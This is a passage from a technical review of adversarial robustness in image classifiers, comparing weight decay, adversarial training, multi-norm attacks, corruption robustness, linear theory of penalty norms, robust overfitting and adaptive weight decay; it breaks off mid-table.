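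This comparison also mixes several causes. The small networks used label smoothing, which discourages confident predictions by training a network to give the correct class a probability somewhat below one. When Galloway and colleagues made fooling images with 50 gradient steps, the small network with weight decay gave them probabilities of 41% to 81%, while the one without it gave 32% to 63%. So weight decay did not make this network less confident on every kind of unfamiliar input.

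Galloway and colleagues concluded that weight decay is better than adversarial training because it remains stable at any strength and reduces all generalisation errors. Their experiments on linear models support only the narrower claim that L2 decay gives moderate robustness to two very different attacks, while FGSM training gives more robustness to one of them. Their CIFAR-10 experiments support using the two methods together. Comparing them as alternatives would require training the same network with neither method, with each alone and with both, tuning the strength of each, and attacking all four versions in several norms.

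### Attacks of several kinds

The pixel attack on the FGSM-trained digit classifier is an example of a more general conflict between robustness to different kinds of attack. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that robustness to one kind can rule out robustness to another. Their proof uses the data constructed by Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature and many weak ones.

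With the numbers from the earlier example, an L∞ attack of size 0.06 can reverse the mean of all 10,000 weak features without touching the strong one. An L1 attack of size 2 can reverse the strong feature without touching the weak ones. As a result, class +1 inputs after the L∞ attack look exactly like class −1 inputs after the L1 attack:

| Class and attack | Strong feature, usual value | Weak features, mean |
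|---|---|---|
| Class +1, L∞ attack | +1 | −0.03 |
| Class −1, L1 attack | +1 | −0.03 |

The same is true with the classes exchanged. Any label a classifier gives such an input is right for one attack and wrong for the other, so the classifier's error rates under the two attacks add up to at least 100%. This is no better than a classifier that ignores the input.

L∞ adversarial training makes the network rely on the strong feature, while very strong weight decay makes it rely mainly on the weak ones. Adversarial training is therefore far more accurate under the L∞ attack. Under the L1 attack, weight decay keeps accuracy above 99%, while adversarial training falls to 0%.

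Real images don't have to be this extreme. Tramèr and Boneh trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 against L∞ attacks of 4/255, L1 attacks of 2000/255, or small rotations and shifts. They also trained networks against two kinds of attack at once, using whichever attack caused the higher loss on each image. In the last two columns of the table, an image counts as correct only if the network withstands both kinds of attack:

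| Training attack | L∞ | L∞ and L1 | L∞ and rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 71.0% | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| L1 | 53.4% | 53.1% | not tested |
| Rotation and shift | 0.0% | not tested | 0.0% |
| Both attacks in the column | not shown | 61.1% | 65.7% |

L∞ training gave little protection against L1 attacks or rotations. L1 training carried over much better, and the L1-trained network still classified over half the images correctly under the L∞ attack. Training against both norms raised the combined accuracy to 61.1%, about five points below the 66.2% that one network would have reached by matching the best specialist against each attack.

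With two perturbation types, this training roughly doubles the computation needed to generate attacks, and it still covers only the attacks on the list. When Tramèr and Boneh combined a smaller rotation with a smaller L∞ perturbation, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% for the network trained on both. Combining L∞ and L1 perturbations lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. For a linear classifier, mixing two norms in this way is no stronger than the better of the two attacks alone, because the score changes in proportion to each part.

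MNIST proved difficult despite its simple images. Networks trained separately against L∞, L1 or L2 attacks did well against their own attack, but a network trained against all three withstood all of them on only about half the test images. Part of the problem was gradient masking. The network's first layer learned to filter out pixel values below about 0.3, which was also the L∞ budget. Most MNIST pixels are black, so an L∞ attack could not push them over this threshold.

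An L1 or L2 attack can concentrate enough of its budget on a few pixels to cross the threshold. But the gradient is zero below the threshold, so PGD fails and the network appears robust until someone uses a gradient-free attack. Adversarial training had thus made the network falsely appear robust to attacks that were part of the training.

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that robust test accuracy fell on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when training and testing covered L1, L2 and L∞ attacks, though more data and a stronger signal still reduced the error. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) also describes tradeoffs between kinds of robustness. Some methods for training against several attacks pick one at random for each step, or favour the kind the network is weakest against. Others compute every attack at each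 step, which becomes computationally demanding as the number of attacks grows.

Another approach is to train against perturbations in one norm and test whether the protection extends to other kinds. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) fine-tunes 40 pretrained networks on six datasets against L∞ perturbations of 4/255, then tests them against L∞, L2 and L1 attacks and common image corruptions. TRADES did better overall than ordinary adversarial training, especially in large networks. Convolutional networks with supervised pretraining on large datasets were often the most robust, so protection against unforeseen perturbations also depends on the architecture and the pretraining.

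### Image corruptions

Corruptions such as fog, blur and camera noise can change an image far more than an adversarial perturbation does, though they do not target a particular network. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, sorted these corruptions by the frequencies they affect. An image is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies carry gradual changes such as shading and high frequencies carry fine detail. Pixel noise has much more high-frequency content than a natural image, while fog and changes in contrast act mostly on low frequencies.

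They tested a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 corruptions at five levels of severity. These are some of the accuracies, averaged over the five levels:

| Test images | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 68.8% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 85.3% |
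| Brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% |

Adversarial training improved accuracy on images with noise and most kinds of blur, but reduced it on images with altered fog, contrast or brightness. Part of this reduction arose because the adversarially trained network was already less accurate on clean images. For example, it was almost as accurate on images with altered brightness as on clean ones. Fog lowered its accuracy by about 15 points relative to clean images, compared with 6 points for the standard network. On the most severe contrast change, earlier work that Yin and colleagues cite found an accuracy of 85.7% with standard training and 55.3% with adversarial training.

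Whether adversarial training helps on balance depends on how one averages the results. It raised mean accuracy over the corruptions by almost four points. Mean corruption error, a common alternative, divides the error on each corruption by the standard network's error before averaging. By that measure, adversarial training was 8% worse than standard training, because it more than doubled the error on brightness and fog, where the standard network's error was small.

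Yin and colleagues then added noise of fixed L2 norm at chosen frequencies. The standard network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training made the network much more robust at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the lowest ones. For noise in a narrow low-frequency band, the standard network had less than half the error rate of the adversarially trained one. This suggests that adversarial training makes a network rely more on features that vary gradually across an image, which fog and contrast changes disturb.

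Frequency does not explain everything, though. When Yin and colleagues trained with noise that had the same average frequency content as fog, accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Natural images have most of their content at low frequencies, so high-frequency disturbances may be easier for a network to ignore than low-frequency ones.

More varied training images gave broader protection. Yin and colleagues removed brightness and contrast changes from AutoAugment, which applies a learned mixture of transformations, and it still reached 86.1% average accuracy on the corruptions and 96.9% on clean images. Its accuracy on corruptions does not make it a defence against adversarial attacks. *Generalist++* (2025) combined several separately trained learners into one network and reported higher accuracy on unseen corruptions than other adversarial training methods.

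### Weight decay outside a chosen threat model

There is much less evidence on how weight decay affects robustness to image corruptions. Yin and colleagues did not vary weight decay in their comparison of training methods. The experiments in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* tuned it for each network, so they do not isolate its effect either.

Weight decay may help with some corruptions, because in both LeNet and the small CIFAR-10 network it produced smoother filters, which respond less to fine pixel noise. The small network's better accuracy on images with swapped colour values fits this explanation. But if weight decay also makes a network rely more on low frequencies, it could increase errors on fog and contrast changes, as adversarial training does. Without tests on these corruptions, the claim that weight decay reduces all generalisation errors goes beyond the evidence.

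Weight decay has a clearer benefit against attacks on a network's explanations, which show how much each part of the input contributed to a decision. An attacker can alter an image so that the explanation changes but the predicted label does not. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) compares convolutional networks trained with five decay coefficients. Coefficients from 0.00005 to 0.005 made the explanations significantly more robust than no decay did, with similar accuracy. Above 0.01, accuracy dropped sharply. Since the label need not change in these attacks, this result does not show that the decision boundary moved further from the data.

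How weight decay affects robustness to ordinary attacks may depend on what the attacker knows. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute network and applies them to the target. In a query attack, the attacker submits inputs to the target and uses its outputs to improve the perturbation. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) studied how weight decay, learning rate, momentum and batch size affect robustness to each type of attack.

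They argue that a smoother network, whose loss has less curvature with respect to the input, is harder to fool with query attacks because the attacker needs a larger perturbation. They also argue that it is easier to fool with examples transferred from a substitute network, because substitutes are typically smooth too, so the two networks' gradients are more likely to point in similar directions. In their experiments, lowering the learning rate improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%, while raising it improved robustness to query attacks by up to 28%.

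If weight decay makes a network smoother, then by the same argument it should help against query-based attacks and hurt against transferred examples. This is less certain than the results for the learning rate. Zimmer and Karame infer smoothness in the input from flatness in the weights, and they checked this link by varying the learning rate. Weight decay, however, can change the measured flatness by rescaling the weights without changing the network's function.

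Adversarial training can improve robustness to transferred examples, at least against one-step attacks. When Goodfellow and colleagues generated FGSM examples on their original maxout network, the adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of them. The original network misclassified 89.4% of the examples generated on itself, but only 40.9% of those generated on the adversarially trained network. So even without adversarial training, a network can be much less vulnerable to examples made for another network than to its own.

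## Adding a weight penalty to adversarial training: predictions from linear theory

Adversarial training of a linear classifier already penalises the dual norm of the weights. Weight decay adds a second penalty, outside the loss and in the L2 norm. Without a bias term, the combined objective is

average of log(1 + exp(−(y w·x − ε‖w‖))) + λ r(w)

where ‖w‖ without a subscript is the dual norm and r(w) is the outer penalty, for example ‖w‖₂² or ‖w‖₁. For linear models, theory can predict when the outer penalty still helps and which norm it should use.

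### A bound with two terms

Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, used a bound on robust test error to study the choice of norm. The bound relies on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of classifiers can fit random labels. Each of the n training points gets a random sign σᵢ of +1 or −1, and the complexity is the best agreement between scores and signs that any permitted weights achieve, averaged over many draws of the signs. A set of classifiers that fits random signs well can also fit chance patterns in the training data.

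Under attack, each point contributes yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖, so the agreement is

average of σᵢyᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖ · (average of σᵢ)

The first part is the same as without an attack. In the second part, the average of n random signs is typically about 1/√n in size, and it raises the agreement only when it is negative, which happens half the time. The complexity is therefore at most

ordinary complexity + (ε / 2√n) · (largest dual norm permitted)

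With high probability, the robust test error is at most the robust training error plus twice this complexity, plus a term that shrinks as 1/√n. The training error here also counts points that the classifier gets right by too small a margin.

The outer penalty determines how large the dual norm can be. Suppose the attack is L∞, so the dual norm is L1, and the penalty keeps the L2 norm to at most W. With d inputs, the L1 norm can reach √d · W if the weights all have the same magnitude. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, that is 28W. A penalty that keeps the L1 norm to at most W removes this factor.

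However, W must be large enough to allow an accurate classifier, and some accurate classifiers have a much larger L1 norm than L2 norm. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares the bounds for sparse data, in which most entries are zero, with those for dense data. The table applies the paper's formula to 10,000 inputs, where a dense vector has 10,000 entries of size 1 and a sparse one has 100, with the rest zero. It omits a factor of 1/(2√n) and a small term common to all the bounds.

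| True weights | Inputs | Bound with L1 penalty | Bound with L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 44,500 + 10,000ε | 10,000 + 10,000ε |
| Sparse | Dense | 445 + 100ε | 1,000 + 1,000ε |
| Dense | Sparse | 44,500 + 10,000ε | 1,000 + 10,000ε |
| Sparse | Sparse | 445 + 100ε | 100 + 1,000ε |

If both the weights and the inputs are sparse, the L2 penalty gives the smaller bound for small perturbation budgets and the L1 penalty for budgets above about 0.38. If the weights are dense and the inputs sparse, the L2 penalty gives the smaller bound at every budget, even though L1 is the dual norm. The bounds can suggest which penalty is better, but they are too loose to predict an error rate, since nearly all of them exceed 100% with 10,000 training points.

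### Exact errors for Gaussian inputs

Vilucchio and colleagues also calculated the errors exactly for a simple data model. The inputs are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, and a hidden weight vector determines the labels, with or without noise. The number of training points n and the number of inputs d go to infinity with n/d fixed. In this limit, the errors depend only on the angle between the learned and true weights and on two norms of the learned weights, all of which can be found by solving a small system of equations.

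They split robust error into ordinary error, the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack, and boundary error, the share that it gets right but that an attack can push across the decision boundary. Without label noise, the ordinary error is the angle between the learned and true weight vectors divided by 180°, so an angle of 18° gives an error of 10%.

For the boundary error, divide the score by ‖w‖₂, which gives it a standard deviation of 1. An L∞ attack can then move the score by

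ε‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂

The ratio of the weights' L1 norm to their L2 norm is 1 if only one weight is non-zero and √d if all d weights are the same size. With 10,000 equal weights, an attack of size 0.01 moves the score by one standard deviation and can change the label of 68% of inputs. With 100 equal weights and the rest zero, the same attack moves the score by a tenth of a standard deviation and can change the label of 8%. An L1 penalty reduces boundary error by favouring weights with a small ratio.

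Because the ratio can grow with √d, Vilucchio and colleagues scaled the budget as 1/√d. At a rescaled budget of 0.2, they compared L1, L2 and L3 penalties, each at its best strength. The L1 penalty gave the lowest robust error when there were few training points per input. L1 also did better than L2 in a wider comparison when data were scarce and the budget was large. Simulations with 1,000 inputs agreed with the calculated errors.

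The L1 penalty's advantage came from the boundary error, which vanished under this penalty but not under the others as n/d approached zero. The ordinary error approached 50% in the same limit, so the L1 classifier did about as well as guessing. The other classifiers did worse than guessing because an adversary could also change some of their correct predictions.

Vilucchio and colleagues then penalised the sum of |wⱼ|ʳ and varied r continuously, with as many training points as inputs. Without an attack, the best r was 2, which they attribute to the Gaussian data. As the budget of an L∞ attack grew, the best r moved smoothly towards 1, so for some budgets a penalty between L1 and L2 was better than either. For attacks limited in the L3/2 norm, whose dual is L3, the best r moved towards 3. The preference for L1 therefore comes from the L∞ attack and not from a general advantage of sparse weights.

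### Attacks that favour some directions

An adversary may be able to change some inputs more easily than others. A limit on the weighted sum of squares a₁δ₁² + a₂δ₂² + … can describe this, with a larger aⱼ making input j harder to change. The square of the dual norm is then w₁²/a₁ + w₂²/a₂ + …, so the matching penalty is heaviest on the weights of the inputs that are easiest to change.

Vilucchio and colleagues tested this with two equal groups of inputs, where changing one group used 2.5 times as much of the attack budget as making the same change to the other. The dual penalty gave lower robust error than ordinary weight decay, and the gap widened as the budget grew. The bound suggests a similar pattern. If the penalties have the same average strength and the same cap, switching from weight decay to the dual penalty makes the bound's ordinary term about 11% larger and its attack term about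 16% smaller.

Tanner and colleagues kept the L2 penalty and varied the attack used in training. In their model, a group of inputs is useful if it is strongly correlated with the label, and robust if much of that correlation remains under the worst attack. They found that training could defend some directions without reducing clean accuracy, but defending others lowered it. With one kind of input and plenty of data, every form of adversarial training performed the same. With several kinds, defending the non-robust inputs could help, and spreading the protection evenly was effective.

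### The optimiser's implicit penalty

Even without an outer penalty, the optimiser biases training towards some solutions over others. Tsilivis and colleagues studied this bias for steepest descent, a family of methods that take the step of a given size that lowers the loss fastest. Measuring step size with the L2 norm gives gradient descent, while the L1 norm gives coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient.

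They assumed that some boundary classifies every attacked training point correctly, and considered the exponential loss with infinitesimally small steps. The weights then converge in direction to the solution of

minimise ‖w‖ₐ + c‖w‖, subject to y w·x ≥ 1 for every training point

Here ‖w‖ₐ is the norm the optimiser uses for its steps, ‖w‖ is again the dual norm of the attack, and c grows with ε. Under L∞ attacks, gradient descent therefore minimises a mixture of the L2 and L1 norms, while coordinate descent minimises the L1 norm alone. At the largest ε for which the assumption holds, every optimiser finds the same boundary.

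In simulations, the choice mattered most at intermediate budgets. When the true weights and inputs were dense, coordinate descent and gradient descent had similar gaps between training and test accuracy in ordinary training. In adversarial training with few examples, the gap in robust accuracy was more than 20 percentage points smaller with coordinate descent. The bounds had predicted no such advantage for dense data, so they are an unreliable guide to the best norm even in linear models.

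The way a model represents its weights can have the same effect as the optimiser. Tsilivis and colleagues replaced each weight wⱼ with a difference of two squares, uⱼ² − vⱼ². This does not change which linear classifiers the model can represent. For a given wⱼ, however, the smallest possible value of uⱼ² + vⱼ² is |wⱼ|, reached when one of the two is zero. A preference for small L2 norm in u and v is therefore a preference for small L1 norm in w. By the same calculation, ordinary weight decay on u and v acts as an L1 penalty on w. (For gradient descent, Tsilivis and colleagues proved convergence only to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum.)

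### Stopping short of a perfect fit

All these optimisers eventually fit every training point. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) showed that fitting every point can increase robust error even when every training label is correct. The usual argument for regularisation, that it stops a model from fitting noise, cannot explain a benefit on noiseless data.

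Their first result is for ridge regression trained without attacks. The test adversary can move each input by an L2 distance of up to ε, but only in directions that leave the true target unchanged. Divide the learned weights into a part along the true weight vector and a part perpendicular to it. Let q be the length of the perpendicular part and R the ordinary squared error. The adversary can increase the size of every residual by εq, and for Gaussian inputs the average robust error is

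R + ε²q² + √(8/π) · εq√R

The effect of shrinking the weights is easy to calculate. With four times as many inputs as training points, the minimum-norm interpolator has an average R of about 0.75 and a q of about 0.43, if the true weights have length 1. Multiplying the interpolator by a constant gives these errors at ε = 0.4:

| Multiply weights by | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
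| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The interpolator is the closest point to the true weights among all combinations of the training inputs, so shrinking it always increases the ordinary error. But shrinking also reduces the perpendicular part, which the attack exploits, and when the shrinkage is small, this benefit outweighs the loss of fit. Ridge regression shrinks some directions more than others, but the tradeoff is similar. Donhauser and colleagues found that the best ridge penalty for ordinary error was zero, while the best penalty for robust error was well above zero and grew with the ratio of input dimensions to training points.

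One reason they gave for not using adversarial training here was that L2 attacks prevent a regression model from interpolating. But Ribeiro and colleagues proved that this is true only above a certain attack budget. Below it, adding a ridge penalty to adversarial training could still reduce robust error.

For classification, Donhauser and colleagues combined L∞ adversarial training with an L2 penalty. They used 1,000 training points, 8,000 input features and a perturbation budget of 0.1, and only the first feature determined the label. Weakening the penalty well beyond the point where robust training accuracy reached 100% increased both ordinary and robust test error. In the simulations, stopping gradient descent early had a similar benefit to keeping the penalty stronger, but Donhauser and colleagues left a formal proof to future work.

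An attack of this size pushes about 8% of the inputs across the true boundary, so their training labels become wrong. To rule out this source of noise, they repeated the training with attacks that could not change the true label and got similar results.

Donhauser and colleagues suggest that the L2 penalty helps by making the weights sparser. The reason is easiest to see when the penalty is very strong. The logistic loss is then nearly a straight line, and training maximises

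w·c − ε‖w‖₁, where c is the average of y x over the training data

for a given L2 norm. The solution moves every entry of c towards zero by ε and sets entries smaller than ε to zero. In this example, the first entry of c is about 0.80, while the other 7,999 are random errors with a standard deviation of about 0.03. A budget of 0.1 removes all but about a dozen of them. For very strong penalties, the formulas give these approximate errors under an unrestricted L∞ attack of 0.1:

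| Weights | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay alone | 41% | 100% |
| Weight decay and adversarial training | 2% | 9% |
| True weights | 0% | 8% |

Weight decay alone leads to the nearest-centroid direction, which here includes thousands of small random weights. Adversarial training removes nearly all of them. Weight decay helps by keeping the scores small. Without it, the L1 penalty inside the loss fades, and training shifts towards increasing the smallest margin, which requires many extra weights because the training inputs are nearly perpendicular. The example favours sparse weights, since only one input coordinate matters.

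When Donhauser and colleagues flipped enough training labels to make a perfect fit impossible, robust error fell in models trained without a penalty, an odd result that supports this account. They do not recommend flipping labels, since a well-chosen L2 penalty always gave lower robust error than no penalty, with or without flipped labels.

### Beyond linear models

These calculations depend on having an exact formula for the worst attack. Tsilivis and colleagues point out that even a linear model on fixed non-linear features generally has no such formula, so we cannot tell from theory which optimiser or penalty suits a given network.

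Their experiments on MNIST compared gradient descent with sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount in the direction that lowers the loss. In networks with one hidden layer that distinguished 2s from 7s, the two methods gave similar accuracy in ordinary training. In adversarial training at ε = 0.2, sign descent was 4.1 percentage points more accurate on attacked test images, averaged over three runs, although both methods fitted all the attacked training images. Sign descent also avoided robust overfitting. In convolutional networks trained on all ten digits, gradient descent did better. The difference between the methods in those networks grew with larger perturbation budgets and fewer training images, as the linear theory suggests, but the theory had not predicted which method would do better.

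Fitting the training data perfectly also harms robustness beyond linear models. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, studied regression with noisy targets and a smooth true function of any shape. Their result covers every method that fits the training data exactly, including neural networks. Without attacks, such a method can still learn at the best possible rate, because its function can spike very narrowly at each noisy training point and be accurate everywhere else. A test input almost never lands on a spike by chance, but an adversary can move it there.

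Peng and Yang proved that fitting the training data exactly adds a term to the worst-case robust error. The term is the expected value of the largest squared noise among the training points within the adversary's reach. More data can therefore make an interpolating method less robust. The noise is typically about one standard deviation with one training point in reach, but the largest noise among 100 points is typically about 2.7 standard deviations. A method that misses each noisy target by a small distance reduces the term, and a method that allows large enough misses reaches the best possible rate.

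This effect disappears when the targets have no noise, unlike the one Donhauser and colleagues found. It also requires training points close to the test input. It may be small for photographs, because a training image within 8/255 of a test image at every pixel would be almost a duplicate.

Peng and Yang also describe a result by Hassani and Javanmard for adversarially trained two-layer networks. Without attacks, networks with more parameters than training points have the lowest error. As the attack grows stronger, these networks no longer have the lowest robust error. They do not fit the training data exactly, so a perfect fit cannot be the only reason that large models lose robustness.

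## Using both in deep networks: what the experiments find

In linear models, an L2 penalty can lower robust error even when adversarial training already fits every attacked training point. Weight decay also helps adversarially trained deep networks, but how much depends on its coefficient and the length of training. It is less effective against the two kinds of overfitting specific to adversarial training.

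### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, a network's test accuracy usually keeps improving, or at least levels off, as the network fits its training data more closely. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that during adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images can instead fall. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 against L∞ attacks of 8/255 for 200 epochs, cutting the learning rate tenfold after epoch 100 and again after epoch 150. Robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut and fell to 48.6% by the end, although the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Clean test accuracy did not reveal this decline, since it rose slightly over the same period, from 86.1% to 86.6%.

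The same thing happened on other datasets and with L2 attacks. The accuracies below are 100% minus the error rates in the paper:

| Dataset and attack | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, L∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

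Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent the decline, and they gave lower peaks. Wider networks reached higher peaks but also lost robustness afterwards.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the epoch with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images. Rice and colleagues showed that early stopping accounted for much of the apparent progress in the field. TRADES, which was regarded as a substantial improvement over PGD training, had a published robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10. With early stopping, PGD training reached 57.7% on the same architecture under the same attack. The published TRADES network also came from an early epoch, and when Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy dropped to about 49%.

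In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) attribute the decline to memorisation. They compared the 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images that networks got wrong most often during training (the hard images) with the 10,000 they got wrong least often (the easy images). When the learning rate fell at epoch 100, robust accuracy began to rise on the hard images and fall on test images. Accuracy on the easy images did not change. Removing hard images from the later part of training improved robust test accuracy, which is stronger evidence for memorisation than the timing alone.

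Attacks make the problem worse because, as in a linear classifier, they raise the loss far more on a correctly classified point near the boundary than on one far from it. Training therefore focuses more on fitting the points near the boundary, which may be unusual or mislabelled.

### Weight penalties compared with early stopping

Weight penalties are a standard way to discourage memorisation, so Rice and colleagues tested whether they could replace early stopping. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with L1 and L2 penalties at a range of strengths. They also tried three ways of varying the training data: cutout, which masks a patch of each image; mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels; and extra images that a standard classifier had labelled. The table shows each method at its best setting:

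| Method | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy of the final network |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| L1 penalty | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| L2 penalty | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| Extra images | 59.8% | 52.9% |

With the L2 penalty, the network still lost 8.8 points after its peak. Rice and colleagues concluded that neither penalty could remove robust overfitting unless it was so strong that the network fitted the data poorly. No method matched early stopping if the network was trained to the end. Adding the L2 penalty to early stopping gained only 0.3 points, whereas adding extra images gained 6.5.

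The results do not clearly favour L1 or L2. Theory for linear models suggests that an L1 penalty suits defending against L∞ attacks, and L1 did end with higher robust accuracy than L2, but its peak was lower. The paper nevertheless describes L2 as better. It also gives the best L2 coefficient as 0.05 in one place and 0.005 in another.

Rice and colleagues' usual recipe for CIFAR-10 already included weight decay with a coefficient of 0.0005, so the experiment shows how little a stronger penalty adds to that recipe, not how training with weight decay compares to training without it.

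### Small changes in weight decay

Using less weight decay than this can do considerable harm. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, listed the settings behind 21 published methods and found that four used a weight decay coefficient of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. They then trained two Wide ResNets, WRN-34-10 and the twice-as-wide WRN-34-20, on CIFAR-10 with each value, using PGD training at 8/255 and keeping the checkpoint from the best epoch.

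| Network | Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 10-step PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0001 | 85.9% | 49.5% | 46.4% |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0002 | 86.1% | 52.1% | 48.7% |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0005 | 86.1% | 56.6% | 52.2% |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0001 | 86.2% | 49.7% | 47.6% |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0002 | 86.7% | 51.4% | 49.0% |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0005 | 87.0% | 57.6% | 53.3% |

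Raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased accuracy under AutoAttack by almost six points in both networks but changed clean accuracy by less than one. Clean accuracy would therefore be almost no help in choosing a weight decay that makes the network robust.

Differences of this size can reverse the ranking of two methods. On WRN-34-10, TRADES reached 50.9% accuracy under AutoAttack with a weight decay coefficient of 0.0002 and 53.8% with 0.0005. At equal weight decay, it beat PGD training by about two points. But TRADES at 0.0002, the coefficient in its original code, scored below PGD training at 0.0005, the coefficient in Rice and colleagues' code. Someone comparing published networks could therefore have attributed a gain from weight decay to the training method.

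Stronger weight decay does more than prevent late overfitting. Networks with less weight decay learned faster at first and began to overfit sooner, so Pang and colleagues repeated the runs and lowered the learning rate before overfitting set in. These networks then matched the clean accuracy of the network with a coefficient of 0.0005, but their robust accuracy was still lower. In plots of slices through input space, the larger coefficient also gave a larger margin between the images and the decision boundary. Galloway and colleagues had already combined the two methods in 2018, in a small network that was fairly robust to several kinds of attack.

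Pang and colleagues' results are consistent with Rice and colleagues', because the two groups tested different ranges of weight decay. Rice and colleagues tested L2 coefficients from 0.0005 to 5, increasing tenfold each time, while Pang and colleagues compared commonly used values of 0.0005 and below. Reducing weight decay below 0.0005 lowered robust accuracy even with early stopping, and raising it well above 0.0005 gave little benefit beyond early stopping. Stutz and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern, since most of their gain came from raising the coefficient from zero to 0.001.

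The best value also depends on the rest of the recipe. *Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports a narrow peak for its own architecture, DS-Net, on CIFAR-10:

| Weight decay | 0.0003 | 0.0004 | 0.0005 | 0.0006 | 0.0007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 82.5% | 85.0% | 85.4% | 84.1% | 83.8% |
| Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD | 48.3% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 52.7% | 49.7% |

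The peak may be this narrow partly because the other settings suited a coefficient of 0.0005. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, networks with some other activation functions, including tanh, did much worse at 0.0005 and needed 0.00005.

A ResNet-18 reached 42.4% robust accuracy under AutoAttack when trained with AdamW, compared with 48.5% when trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. The initial learning rate was 0.0001 for AdamW and 0.1 for SGD. If the weight decay coefficient was 0.0005 for both, AdamW shrank the weights only a thousandth as much per step as SGD did, so its lower accuracy may be partly due to having almost no weight decay.

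### Adaptive weight decay

Ghiasi and colleagues argued that no fixed coefficient is right throughout training. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, small coefficients led to robust overfitting, while large ones kept the network from fitting the data. Even the best fixed value, 0.00089, allowed some overfitting. Their alternative, adaptive weight decay, resets the coefficient at every training step:

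1. The training program attacks the images in the batch and computes the gradient ∇L of the adversarial loss with respect to the weights.
2. It computes a new coefficient, λₜ = c · ‖∇L‖₂ / ‖w‖₂, where c is a constant that the user chooses, typically about 0.022.
3. It smooths the coefficient by adding 90% of the new value to 10% of the previous smoothed value.
4. It subtracts α(∇L + λw) from the weights, where α is the learning rate and λ is the smoothed coefficient.

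Apart from the smoothing, the pull of weight decay is always a fixed fraction c of the size of the loss gradient. Suppose c is 0.022 and the weight norm is 50. The coefficient is then 0.00044 if the gradient has length 1, and 0.00132 if it has length 3. If the weight norm is 10 and the gradient has length 1, the coefficient is 0.0022. The penalty is weaker when the loss is nearly flat and stronger when some examples still produce large gradients. The penalty inside the adversarial loss for linear regression also grows when the model fits the data badly.

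Adaptive decay has a further effect in layers followed by normalisation. The gradient in such a layer has length G/‖w‖₂, so each step shrinks the weights by a fraction αcG/‖w‖₂². Under plain gradient descent on a single layer, this balances the growth from the gradient steps when

‖w‖₂² = αG / 2c

The effective learning rate α/‖w‖₂² is then 2c/G, which does not depend on α. With a fixed coefficient λ′, it is √(2αλ′)/G, which falls as the schedule lowers α. This calculation suggests why adaptive decay could be less sensitive to the learning rate, although real training uses momentum and may not reach this balance. Ghiasi and colleagues reported that, in ordinary training on CIFAR-100 with a learning rate of 1, accuracy was 69.67% lower with fixed decay than with adaptive decay.

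They then compared fixed and adaptive decay in adversarial training. These are the results for CIFAR-100 with seven-step PGD training at 8/255, early stopping and the best setting found for each method:

| Network | Decay | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Fixed, 0.00211 | 58.04% | 21.94% | 22.7 |
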